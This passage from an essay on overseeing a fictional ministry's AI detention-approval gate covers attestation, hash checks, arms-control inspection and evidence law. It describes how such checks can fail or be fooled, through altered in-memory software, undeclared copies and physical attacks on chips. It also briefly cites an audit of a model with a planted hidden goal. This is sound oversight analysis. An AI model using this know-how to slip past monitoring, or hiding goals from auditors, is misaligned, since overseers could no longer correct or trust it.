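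Mechler found a worse problem in August, when he examined the next version. The tool needed two memory sticks, one with data from the voting equipment and one with the checking programs and the trusted hashes. He forgot to add the file of trusted hashes, so the tool had nothing to compare the equipment's data against, but it still reported that the firmware matched (*Voting System Examination of Election Systems & Software EVS 6.1.1.0*, Mechler, 2020).

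The cause was a small programming error. The vendor's tool used a common program called diff, which prints the differences between two files. When diff can't find one of the files, it prints no differences and sends an error message through a separate channel. The tool checked only the list of differences, so it reported a match whenever the list was empty. Diff also returns a number when it finishes: 0 if the files are the same, 1 if they differ and 2 if something went wrong. Checking this number would have caught the missing file. The error affected the checks for three ballot scanners and three models of voting machine.

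Project Veraison had a similar flaw. It accepted an old attestation report because it never compared the nonce. In both cases, a skipped check looked like a successful one. Before relying on a verifier, the invented country's court should run it once with no reference values and reject it unless it reports a clear failure.

Mechler also reported that ES&S had disclosed at a related examination that its own staff sometimes ran the hash check instead of its customers, which he called "at best, a conflict of interest". The company told Zetter that customers had always performed the check. In a letter it quoted to her, ES&S said that its technicians did not complete hash verifications after an upgrade, but did compare the installed version with the certified one in another way. So even by the company's account, the technicians who installed the software also confirmed that it was the right version.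 In the ministry's case, the company that built the gate would be confirming its own installation.

Mechler still recommended certifying the system, which had counted the test votes accurately. He advised counties to run the check themselves, with one person performing it and another watching. He also warned that he would not recommend future versions unless the vendor substantially improved the process.

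Mechler (2022) reported in *Voting System Examination of Election Systems & Software EVS 6.2.0.0* that most of the problems were gone. The tool alerted users to missing files, had fewer steps, and compared the management system with hashes from the test laboratory. Mechler's warning probably helped, because the vendor needed his state's approval for its next version. The overseers of the ministry's gate would have similar influence if the company needed their approval for each new build.

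But the new procedure for the management system ran on the same computer that officials were checking, so altered software could interfere with the result. Mechler wanted a separate computer to do the comparison. Officials already checked the scanners and voting machines that way. The separate computer they used had an outdated operating system, though, and Mechler made updating it a condition of certification.

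He also recalled that an earlier installation method had caused one file to fail the check. An innocent mismatch like this is dangerous if officials get used to it. If the ministry's verifier always reports a mismatch in a harmless logo file and everyone learns to ignore it, an attacker knows which file nobody will examine.

A correct hash check would not have prevented the best-known failure of these machines. In November 2019 some machines in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, credited votes wrongly because of an unusual ballot layout. Watson wrote that the error became obvious because one candidate seemed to get no votes. According to Mechler, the vendor had not fixed the bug in any certified version by February 2020, so a machine running exactly the certified software could have made the same mistake. The county found the right totals by scanning the paper ballots on another device. The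 ministry's overseers would likewise need records outside the gate, such as the list of people actually in custody.

### Measuring equipment in the host's hands

Arms inspectors have a harder version of this problem. Suppose one country promises to dismantle a nuclear warhead and another sends inspectors to confirm that a sealed container holds plutonium. A radiation detector can confirm it, but a full reading would reveal secrets about the weapon. The host may fear that a detector brought by the inspectors will record those secrets, while the inspectors may fear that one supplied by the host is rigged to give the result the host wants.

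Britain and Norway began working on this together in 2007. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and United Kingdom, 2010) describes an information barrier, a device they designed jointly. A detector feeds a sealed-off electronic unit, which shows a green light if the container holds the declared material and a red one if it does not. The unit then deletes the data. Inspectors see only the light, so they have to be confident in how the device works.

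For this reason the designers used ordinary commercial parts and made the unit easy to inspect. Before a measurement, the inspectors can ask the host to swap any module for another, and then take the removed one apart. After the measurement, they can examine every module except the one that processed the data, because it could contain secrets. Each country built a prototype, and both prototypes worked in a June 2009 exercise in Norway that used a cobalt source in place of the warhead.

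The ministry's overseers could use the same idea when they choose a gate server. The ministry supplies ten identical machines, and the court's expert draws one by lot to go into service and sends the other nine to a laboratory. If the ministry has altered one machine, there is a 10 percent chance that it goes into service and a 90 percent chance that it goes to the laboratory. If the budget covers taking apart only three of the nine, the ministry's best plan is to alter two machines, which gives it a 13 percent chance of getting an altered machine into service unnoticed and a 53 percent chance of being caught. These figures assume that the laboratory recognizes any alteration in the machines it takes apart, which is optimistic for a modern processor.

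The draw protects the machine only until it enters the ministry's building. In the 2009 exercise, the inspectors relied on seals, photographs of the seals, and cameras to keep track of the containers. The host supplied all the equipment in the secure area, and its staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched. The two sides held the results jointly until the host released them. But nobody authenticated the host's equipment during the exercise, so the inspectors took much of it on trust.

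A second exercise, held in Britain in December 2010, went less well. The countries swapped roles, and the British hosts had instructions to put security first and to answer requests without volunteering anything. According to the UK government (2012), the two sides agreed that the host would supply and operate the equipment but would accept random selection and inspections to confirm the results.

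Even under those terms, the Norwegian inspectors left with an incomplete picture of the site, according to *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by the two governments. The inspectors received no plans of the building, and the host would not explain how its containers were built. They could not judge whether the seals would hold or whether the host could fool the detector. The two governments concluded that custody has to cover the inspection equipment at every stage, including delivery and removal.

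The overseers' verifier inside a classified network would be in the same position as the detector. The ministry would worry that the verifier leaked secrets, and the overseers would worry that the ministry had tampered with it. To ease both worries, the ministry's engineers and the court's expert could read the verifier's program together, agree exactly what it sends out, and build two copies independently. Unlike the information barrier, the verifier should keep its data so that the court has something to send to a second expert if the ministry disputes a result. The ministry could keep the full reports on site under a seal that only the court may break.

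### From the casino to the data centre

Nevada's Board can inspect every gaming device in the state, and a casino must accept this to stay in business. A court's technician may have no clearance to enter the ministry's data centre, and the ministry decides who gets clearance. In the British and Norwegian exercises, foreign inspectors without clearances entered sensitive sites without compromising security, which suggests that this obstacle is smaller than it looks. The 2009 hosts checked identities, took away phones and watches, covered sensitive objects, escorted the visitors and read their notes before they left.

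These precautions take planning, which makes surprise visits difficult. The two governments wrote that improvised visits are unlikely to be very useful, since a nervous host will restrict them heavily. A casino inspector can arrive unannounced because there is little to hide on a gaming floor. At the ministry, the two sides could agree in advance on the rooms, route, escorts and equipment, and leave only the date open.

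The ministry's case is also easier because the gate's hash reveals nothing about police operations, whereas a warhead's composition is secret. The visitors would need to see only the server's casing, its seals and its attestation report, not the records or the AI's output.

The consequences of a failed check also differ, and that difference is harder to overcome. A casino risks its licence, and a voting machine vendor risks losing a state's business. A casino owner may also want to find a rigged machine because it could be overpaying a cheat. The ministry has no licence to lose, and if the minister ordered the change, nobody there may want to report it.

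### No physical signal

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory regard nuclear arms control as a good model for limiting military AI, but think its present methods are not ready for the task. Arms control, they write, rests on physical measurements that trained experts can check against an objective standard. For example, a 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, and inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. In their view, AI systems offer no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome before it happens.

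The objection holds for the model that chooses whom to detain, because the model's hash does not reveal how it will behave. Fujimoto and Benz note that research on the inner workings of such models has not produced evidence that experts generally accept. The objection is much weaker for a gate that counts signatures, because experts can read the whole program.

Physical measurement is also less direct than the missile example suggests. The inspectors in Britain could in principle measure plutonium's radiation, but they still left unsure whether a host could fake the reading. Inspectors always rely on a device to measure the material, and that device has its own software and chain of custody. An attestation report has the same weakness, and the physical attacks that chip makers exclude from their guarantees are one way to fake it.

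AI lacks a signal that inspectors can detect without the owner's cooperation. In the 2009 exercise, the inspectors swept rooms for radiation before and after the work and monitored everything that went in and out, except the sealed containers declared to hold the weapon or its parts. They used both gamma and neutron detectors because it is harder to shield a hidden source from both. A similar sweep would not find a second copy of the ministry's AI, and an attestation report comes only from a machine whose owner allows it to produce one. Help Net Security suggests starting with computing power, which does leave a measurable footprint, but the ministry's second system could run on a single server.

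Unlike the warhead inspectors, who could measure the object but not see its design, the gate's overseers can read the gate's design if the ministry allows it, but they can't detect an undeclared copy. In London in 2011, delegates from 13 countries met the British and Norwegian teams and discussed what they called the initialization problem, which is how to know that an object entering the inspection system is what the host says it is. For the gate, experts can largely solve this by rebuilding the program from its source code. If the ministry kept the source code secret, the overseers would have neither the design nor a signal to measure, and would be worse off than the warhead inspectors.

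## How courts and legislatures could use the evidence

Suppose the invented ministry lets the experts read the gate's source code, and the court's expert collects signed reports from the gate server on the mornings of 3 and 4 May. A judge then has to decide whether to admit the reports and how much they prove. If the country used the US Federal Rules of Evidence, she could rely on existing rules for machine-generated records.

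### Getting a report admitted

The side that offers the report first has to show that it is authentic, meaning that it came from the ministry's gate server on 4 May. Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find this. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a witness can meet this requirement by describing the process that produced a record and showing that the process gives an accurate result. For an attestation report, the witness would explain how the server hashes each program as it loads, how the chip signs the registers and the nonce, and how anyone can check the signature.

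Courts seldom write about this rule. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, found 19 federal opinions between January 2020 and April 2026 that discussed it. The side offering the evidence had used the rule in only two of them.

Since December 2017, a written certificate has been able to replace the witness. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic process generates, and Rule 902(14) covers verified copies of data, usually checked by comparing hashes. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016), a Judicature article, gives the example of a computer that automatically logs every USB stick plugged into it. A technician certifies how the computer keeps the log, that the method is accurate and that the printout matches the log. If the other side doesn't dispute this before trial, the technician doesn't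 have to appear in court. The invented ministry's server also automatically logs what it loads, so Rule 902(13) suits its reports, and Rule 902(14) would cover the expert's copy of the event log.

Joseph's *Self Authentication of Electronic Evidence* sets out the formal requirements for the certificate. It must follow a federal statute or Supreme Court rule, typically the statute on declarations under penalty of perjury, and the other side must receive it in advance together with the evidence. It must also give reasons, and courts have refused certificates that did not. A federal court in Mississippi held that data from a UPS truck was not self-authenticating because the accompanying certificates did not address whether the system was accurate. A certificate stating only that "the server passed attestation" could fail for the same reason.

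Rule 902(13) requires the person who signs to be qualified but does not require them to be independent. An engineer at the ministry could sign, and the court would again have the ministry's own declaration, although this time other experts could recheck the record it concerns.

The hearsay rule, which generally keeps out statements people made outside court, applies to people's words inside a machine's record but not to the machine's own output. If the ministry offered the detention order to prove that the detainees were dangerous, the reasons an official typed would be hearsay, but the gate's record of which keys signed would not.

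Admitting the information also doesn't establish that it is right. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that Rule 902(13) covers authenticity and does not assure reliability. Rule 702, on expert testimony, covers reliability. An expert who uses two reports, a restart counter and a set of seals to conclude that the gate was in force is giving an opinion, so the side that calls her must show that, more likely than not, she had sufficient facts and applied reliable methods reliably.

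A court would probably accept the mathematics of hashes and signatures easily, so the detainees' lawyers would do better to ask whether the expert rebuilt the gate herself or took the hash from the company, and who could open the server room. The ministry could not exclude a failed report merely by arguing that someone could in theory have forged it, because courts want credible grounds for suspecting tampering, such as a broken seal. If the judge trusted neither side's expert, she could appoint another under Rule 706, whom both sides could cross-examine.

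### Proposed Rule 707

A party could try to avoid Rule 702 by offering a machine's conclusion without an expert. Furman's example is a facial recognition result presented by someone who ran the system but doesn't know how it works. In August 2025 the committee published a draft Rule 707 that would have applied the Rule 702 standards to such "machine-generated evidence", with an exception for simple scientific instruments. Lawyers could have disputed whether a security chip fell within that exception.

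The committee rewrote the draft in May 2026 to cover only artificial intelligence, which it defines as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. An attestation report, which contains hashes and a signature, does none of these. The verifier only checks whether numbers are equal, whereas the committee's draft note describes AI as making predictions or drawing inferences from data, although a lawyer might argue that reporting a pass is a decision. The draft would apply more naturally to the ministry's AI model, for example if the ministry offered the model's summary of the police files to justify a detention. The ministry would then ordinarily need an expert to explain how the model reliably produced the summary.

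The draft note also lists what a judge should consider, including which records the system keeps and deletes, whether others can reproduce or audit its output, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it. A judge could already ask these questions about an attestation system under Rule 702.

The rule may never take effect. The Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing the first draft and later sent a letter predicting "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation" (Law360, *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*). In June 2026 the committee that supervises all the federal rules took no action on the revised version (National Law Review, *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). Experts who met the evidence committee in Boston on 15 October struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software (Baker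 Botts, *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes*, 2026). By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI project (Overley, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, 2026). According to the Texas Law Review essay, even a revived draft could not take effect before December 2029. Until then, any American court that receives an attestation report will have to use the existing rules.

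### What the expert could certify

In the invented case, the court's expert could truthfully sign a certificate like this:

> 1. At 9:10 a.m. on 3 May and 9:25 a.m. on 4 May, I sent a new random number to the ministry's gate server. Each time, a signed report containing that number arrived within five seconds.
> 2. The key that signed both reports belongs to a chip that its manufacturer has certified. I recorded that key when I inspected and sealed the server on 12 January. When I checked on 4 May, the manufacturer had not revoked the certificate.
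> 3. Both reports contain the value that the approved gate, its settings and its list of approvers produce. I read the source code and compiled the approved gate myself.
> 4. Both reports contain the same restart count, so the server did not restart between them.
> 5. The gate's receipt for the order of 3 May has a valid signature from the key that both reports identify as the gate's. It records approvals made with the keys registered to the minister and the police chief.
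> 6. Before these checks, I gave my software an old report, an altered report and a report for which it had no reference value. It rejected all three.

The ministry's lawyers would probably like her to add some shorter and more reassuring sentences, but she would have to refuse.

| Sentence to refuse | Why she can't sign it |
|---|---|
| "The gate worked properly all night." | The reports show what the server loaded, and someone could have altered the program in memory afterward. |
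| "The minister and the police chief approved the order." | She knows which keys signed, but not who used them. |
| "Nobody tampered with the chip." | She saw intact seals on her visits, and the chip's maker does not promise to withstand physical attacks. |
| "The gate has no faults." | She read the program and tested it, but careful readers miss bugs. |
| "No mass-detention order went out another way." | The reports describe only this server. |

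She may still have to testify about some of the sentences she can sign. The Judicature article warns that a certificate should not become a "Trojan Horse" for a witness's interpretation. In its example of a drug prosecution, a certificate can authenticate a laboratory machine's reading, but a chemist who gives a written opinion that the sample contained heroin must testify. The comparison with the approved gate in her third sentence is close to an opinion. If prosecutors charged an administrator with replacing the gate, he would be entitled to cross-examine her about that comparison.

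The official note to Rule 901(b)(9), reproduced in Justia's *Rule 902*, allows a court to take judicial notice that a process is accurate, meaning the court accepts this without proof. A court could reasonably do that for the mathematics of SHA-256, but not for a particular attestation report, because the report's accuracy also depends on the chip, the seals and the checking software.

### The Horizon case

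English courts trusted computer records even more readily, which contributed to one of the worst miscarriages of justice in British history. From 1999, the Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Over the next 16 years, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches, of theft, fraud and false accounting, largely on the basis of Horizon figures that showed shortfalls at their branches.

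A sub-postmaster who had taken nothing might suspect that somebody else had changed the branch's records, but the Post Office long denied that this was possible. In 2015, responding to a BBC documentary, it said publicly that Horizon had no function for editing transactions a branch had recorded. Earlier that year, while preparing to appear before a parliamentary committee, its chief executive, Paula Vennells, emailed colleagues to ask whether anyone could access the system remotely, and wrote that she hoped the answer was no. A public inquiry released the email in 2024.

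In a civil case that 555 claimants brought against the Post Office, the former Fujitsu engineer Richard Roll testified in 2019 that his team could and did change branch data remotely. A Fujitsu manager disputed this in one written statement and had to correct himself in a later one. Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions without a sub-postmaster's knowledge. In the older version of Horizon, an inserted transaction could look like the sub-postmaster's own. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in May 2024 Parliament passed an act quashing hundreds more.

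The law had made these errors harder to expose. Until 2000, a party who used a computer record in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, which had found it impractical. Courts then went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it does not. Defendants needed that evidence, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held it. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, and the Post Office resisted handing it over even in the civil case.

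In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. It did not want a reform to obstruct everyday digital evidence such as text messages. The American committee has much the same difficulty with defining AI. The consultation closed in April 2025 with the presumption still in force.

Attestation would have solved only part of the Horizon problem. It could have shown which version of the software each branch was running, but Fujitsu's engineers changed records through access the system gave support staff, so the software on the branch computers could have matched every reference value while the accounts were wrong. The certificate for the ministry's gate should therefore come with a list of everything people can do to the gate remotely while the approved build is running. The detainees should also receive the company's log of known errors without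 having to prove a fault first.

Horizon also shows the danger of treating a discrepancy reported by a computer as proof of dishonesty, and a failed attestation check is such a discrepancy. Suppose someone tampers with the ministry's gate on one day in 1,000 and the daily check catches it nine times in ten, while a routine update or faulty log causes a failed check on 2 percent of the other days. In 100,000 days, tampering would cause 90 failures and innocent faults about 2,000, so only about 4 percent of failures would point to tampering. A judge would be right to demand an explanation for every failure, but should not convict an administrator on a failure alone.

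### Secret records

The ministry might refuse to give the court any report, arguing that its systems are classified. In the United States, the executive could invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence if disclosure would endanger national security, even if the other side can't continue its case without that evidence.

The Supreme Court established the modern form of the state secrets privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three civilian engineers had died when an Air Force bomber crashed in 1948, and their widows asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, submitting statements that the report concerned secret equipment. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal, though no court had read the report. When the report became public decades later, the families found accounts of poor maintenance and no details of the secret equipment. In 2005, a federal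 appeals court rejected their claim that the Air Force had defrauded the courts.

The judges in *Reynolds* had to choose between demanding a secret document and trusting a statement about it. With attestation, a judge would not need to see any police file to learn whether the approved gate was running. The executive could still claim the state secrets privilege over the result, for example by arguing that it would reveal when a secret command server changed its software. A statute could try to override the claim, but it would have to be explicit. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a statute letting judges review surveillance evidence in private had not displaced the privilege, partly because the statute did not mention it.

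Criminal courts have a better tool in the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, which lets a judge allow the government to replace a classified document with a summary or an admission of the relevant facts. A statement that the gate server was running the approved build at 9:25 a.m. on 4 May would make a good substitute for a full attestation report. The act does not apply to civil cases, so Congress would have to extend it to cover a lawsuit by detainees.

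The court would also need an expert with a security clearance, and the executive decides who gets one. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that outside bodies generally may not second-guess decisions to deny clearances. An agency could therefore exclude an expert it found too inquisitive. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court partly avoids this problem. Since 2015, it has had a standing panel of outside advisers who are eligible for clearances, and the panel can include specialists in communications technology. The invented court would benefit from having its experts cleared before a dispute begins.

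Judges also defer to the executive's account of security matters, as two of the three judges did in upholding Claude's exclusion in September 2026. In lawsuits over access to government documents, however, American courts give an agency's sworn statement substantial weight only if no other evidence contradicts it or suggests bad faith. Outsiders usually have no such evidence. A failed attestation report collected by the court's own expert would be contrary evidence, and the judge could then ask for more than a sworn statement.

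### Commitments to secret orders

Cryptography can also let the public check some facts about orders that stay secret. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018), Jonathan Frankle, Sunoo Park and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a way to do this for the sealed orders that let American investigators obtain people's electronic records from companies. The person investigated may never learn of the order, and the public can't tell how many such orders judges sign or whether investigators stay within them.

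In one design, a judge who signs a sealed order publishes a commitment to it, a number that fixes the text without revealing it. Suppose the order's hash is 47 and the judge picks a secret random number, 83. A toy hash function combines the two into 30, and she publishes the 30. If she later reveals the order and the 83, anyone can check that they produce 30. If someone had changed the order so that its hash was 48, the result would be 33. Because outsiders don't know the random number, they can't guess likely texts and test whether they give 30.

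The investigators and the company also publish commitments as they act on the order, along with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a reader verify that a hidden document has some property without learning anything else about it. A proof could show that the data a company handed over was within the limits of the judge's order.

The design also produces statistics without revealing any judge's own numbers. A judge who signed 14 orders could split that number into 40, −31 and 5 and send each part to a different server. Each server adds up the parts it receives from all the judges and publishes only its total. The three totals add up to the number of orders nationwide, but no server receives any judge's full count.

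Frankle and colleagues built a prototype and found that the calculations were fast enough for the whole federal judiciary. Their mathematics guarantees that the published entries are consistent with one another and that nobody has changed them later, but not that people enter the truth, or enter anything at all. The system needs judges, investigators and companies to take part and run the software. No court is known to have adopted it.

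An attested gate would reduce that reliance on people, because it can automatically publish a commitment to every receipt. In the invented country, the official gazette could print the day's commitments with a proof that each hidden receipt has two valid signatures from the approved list. Newspapers would learn how many orders the gate had released but not whom the orders named. Years later, a court could open the commitment for 3 May and confirm that the ministry had not rewritten the order.

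### What American legislators have asked for

Legislatures have no rules of evidence, so a committee can consider any report it likes. It is harder to get a report and to have somebody who can read it. A Government Accountability Office (GAO) review published on 14 October 2026 shows what Congress currently learns by asking. The GAO surveyed ten officials, each involved in a different one of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the tools identify targets and others process surveillance. Three of the officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

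Ten projects are too few to say how common this is, and some were at an early stage. The principles are also nonbinding guidance in a 2021 memo. Still, an official who does not know whether monitoring will continue could not usefully assure a committee that it will. The office meant to help project teams follow the principles had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon deal with the staffing and define the responsibilities of its oversight office more clearly. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October.

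Several senators introduced bills on military AI in 2026.

| Bill | What it would require | Who would supply the proof |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin, March) | No use of AI to authorize a nuclear launch, and human authorization for lethal autonomous strikes | The Defense Department |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand, June) | Senior approval for certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI | The Defense Department |
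| HALO Act (Schiff, June) | A commander with final authority over the use of force, records of how targets were selected, and a new review after significant changes to the AI | The Defense Department |
| S. 5601 (Banks and Gillibrand, September) | Reports by large AI contractors on their security, recertified at least every 90 days | The contractor |

MeriTalk summarizes the first three bills, and The Vanguard USA (2026) summarizes S. 5601. None of the requirements they describe calls for technical proof such as an attestation report. Gillibrand's approval rule is the closest to an authorization gate, but a department could comply with a paper form. Attestation would help most with Schiff's bill, because a new review can't begin until someone notices that the AI has changed, and a changed hash would show that.

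S. 5601 would give a contractor 72 hours to report an incident that poses an acute national security risk, and the Secretary of Defense would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees. The incidents it covers include sabotage and manipulation of a model. But the bill is aimed at spies and disloyal employees at AI companies. If the Defense Department itself altered a system, the contractor might not know, and any report it made would go first to the Secretary. Any of the four bills that Congress does not pass before its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

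### Approval by Congress and an outside evaluator

O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes that Congress approve the most dangerous uses of AI one by one. A statute would forbid advanced AI by default in a list of "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations and domestic intelligence. To get an exception, the president would send Congress a description of the system, its safeguards, its authorized users and its test results. Congress would negotiate changes and then pass an ordinary law permitting that deployment. Officials who willfully broke the ban, and vendors who willfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

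O'Keefe compares congressional approval of AI systems to the Senate's power to confirm senior officials, since a few AI systems may come to do the work of whole departments. Unlike a confirmed official, though, an approved system can become a different one overnight if the agency replaces its software. Attestation could show whether the agency is running the system Congress approved. O'Keefe would have each approval list the changes the agency may make without further approval, such as security fixes. To enforce that list, someone has to examine each new version and, if its changes are permitted, add its hash to the approved values.

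O'Keefe accepts that a gridlocked Congress may supervise the executive badly, but argues that no supervision would be worse. He also wants Congress to have its own research office with a permanent staff of experts, some working for the majority party and some for the minority. If both groups could rebuild a gate and compare hashes, they could easily settle a technical dispute between the parties.

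The Foundation for American Innovation proposes an outside evaluator, housed in the GAO or a new body. It cites an experiment in which auditors looked for a hidden goal that researchers had planted in a model. Auditors with the model's weights and training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. An evaluator of the gate would likewise need the source code as well as the running program. Forethought proposes that agencies log all government use of AI as federal records, which they may not destroy without the National Archives' approval. It also suggests that software automatically flag suspicious behaviour to a court or a committee. Gate receipts and failed attestation reports would both be suitable for this.

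The U.S. Constitution limits what an evaluator in the legislative branch could do. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not give executive powers to the head of the GAO, because Congress can remove him. The GAO could therefore check a gate and report a failure, but Congress probably could not let it block an order. A congressional committee could not hold that power either, because *INS v. Chadha* (1983) requires Congress to act through legislation when it changes people's legal rights. A court would be the natural body to stop an order after the GAO reports a failure.

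### What a statute would have to specify

A legislature that wanted to rely on attestation would have to specify which build is approved, how often somebody checks, who verifies the reports, and what happens when a report fails or is missing. Vague wording on any of these would let the ministry comply without being checked. The right-hand column gives possible wording for the invented country.

| Matter | Vague wording | More precise wording |
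|---|---|---|
| Approved build | "The ministry shall use an approved gate." | "The audit office shall publish the hash of each approved gate, including its settings and list of approvers, before first use." |
| Frequency of checks | "The ministry shall arrange regular checks." | "The server shall answer a check every hour, after each restart, and within ten minutes before and after each mass-detention order." |
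| Verifier | "A qualified person shall certify the result." | "The audit office shall run the verifier and send every result to the court and the committee. The court may order a second check." |
| Failed or missing report | "The ministry shall investigate any irregularity." | "Unless the ministry proves otherwise, the court shall presume that no gate was in force for an order without a passing report." |

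The approved build should also include any other files the gate loads. The statute should state who may approve a security fix at short notice.

Checking the gate at each order matters more than adding routine checks, which would still usually miss an altered gate that ran for only twenty minutes. Mass-detention orders should be rare, so producing a fresh report before and after each one would take almost no extra work.

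Hourly checks will also leave gaps that have innocent causes. If network faults cause one request in 500 to fail, about 18 of the year's 8,760 reports will be missing. If the faults were unrelated, a second attempt fifteen minutes later would reduce this to about one missing report every 29 years. But a single outage often blocks both attempts, so the statute also needs a procedure for outages. The ministry could log the outage when it happens, and the verifier could collect a report with the restart counter as soon as the connection returns.

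The last row of the table matters most, because existing law gives an overseer little help when evidence is missing. Under Rule 37(e) of the American civil procedure rules, a judge may presume that lost electronic information was unfavourable to a party only if that party intended to deprive the other side of it. Restarting the ministry's server erases the registers, and the ministry can nearly always describe a restart as maintenance. A statutory presumption against the ministry would remove the need to prove intent. This would reverse the English presumption in the Horizon cases and be fairer, because the ministry controls the server and can keep it reporting.

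The presumption should affect the order, not the guilt of any official. If no passing report covered the order of 3 May, the ministry would have to bring each detainee before a judge within, say, 48 hours and prove the approvals another way, for instance by having the officials testify that they signed. If it could not, the judge would release the detainees. A prosecutor who charged an administrator with replacing the gate would still have to prove it with other evidence.

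The statute should also state who can bring a failed report to court. Unlike detainees, people under surveillance often do not know that they are targets. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups could not challenge a surveillance law because they could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or certainly would. For a gate on surveillance, the statute could require the audit office to take each failed report to a judge itself, in private if necessary.
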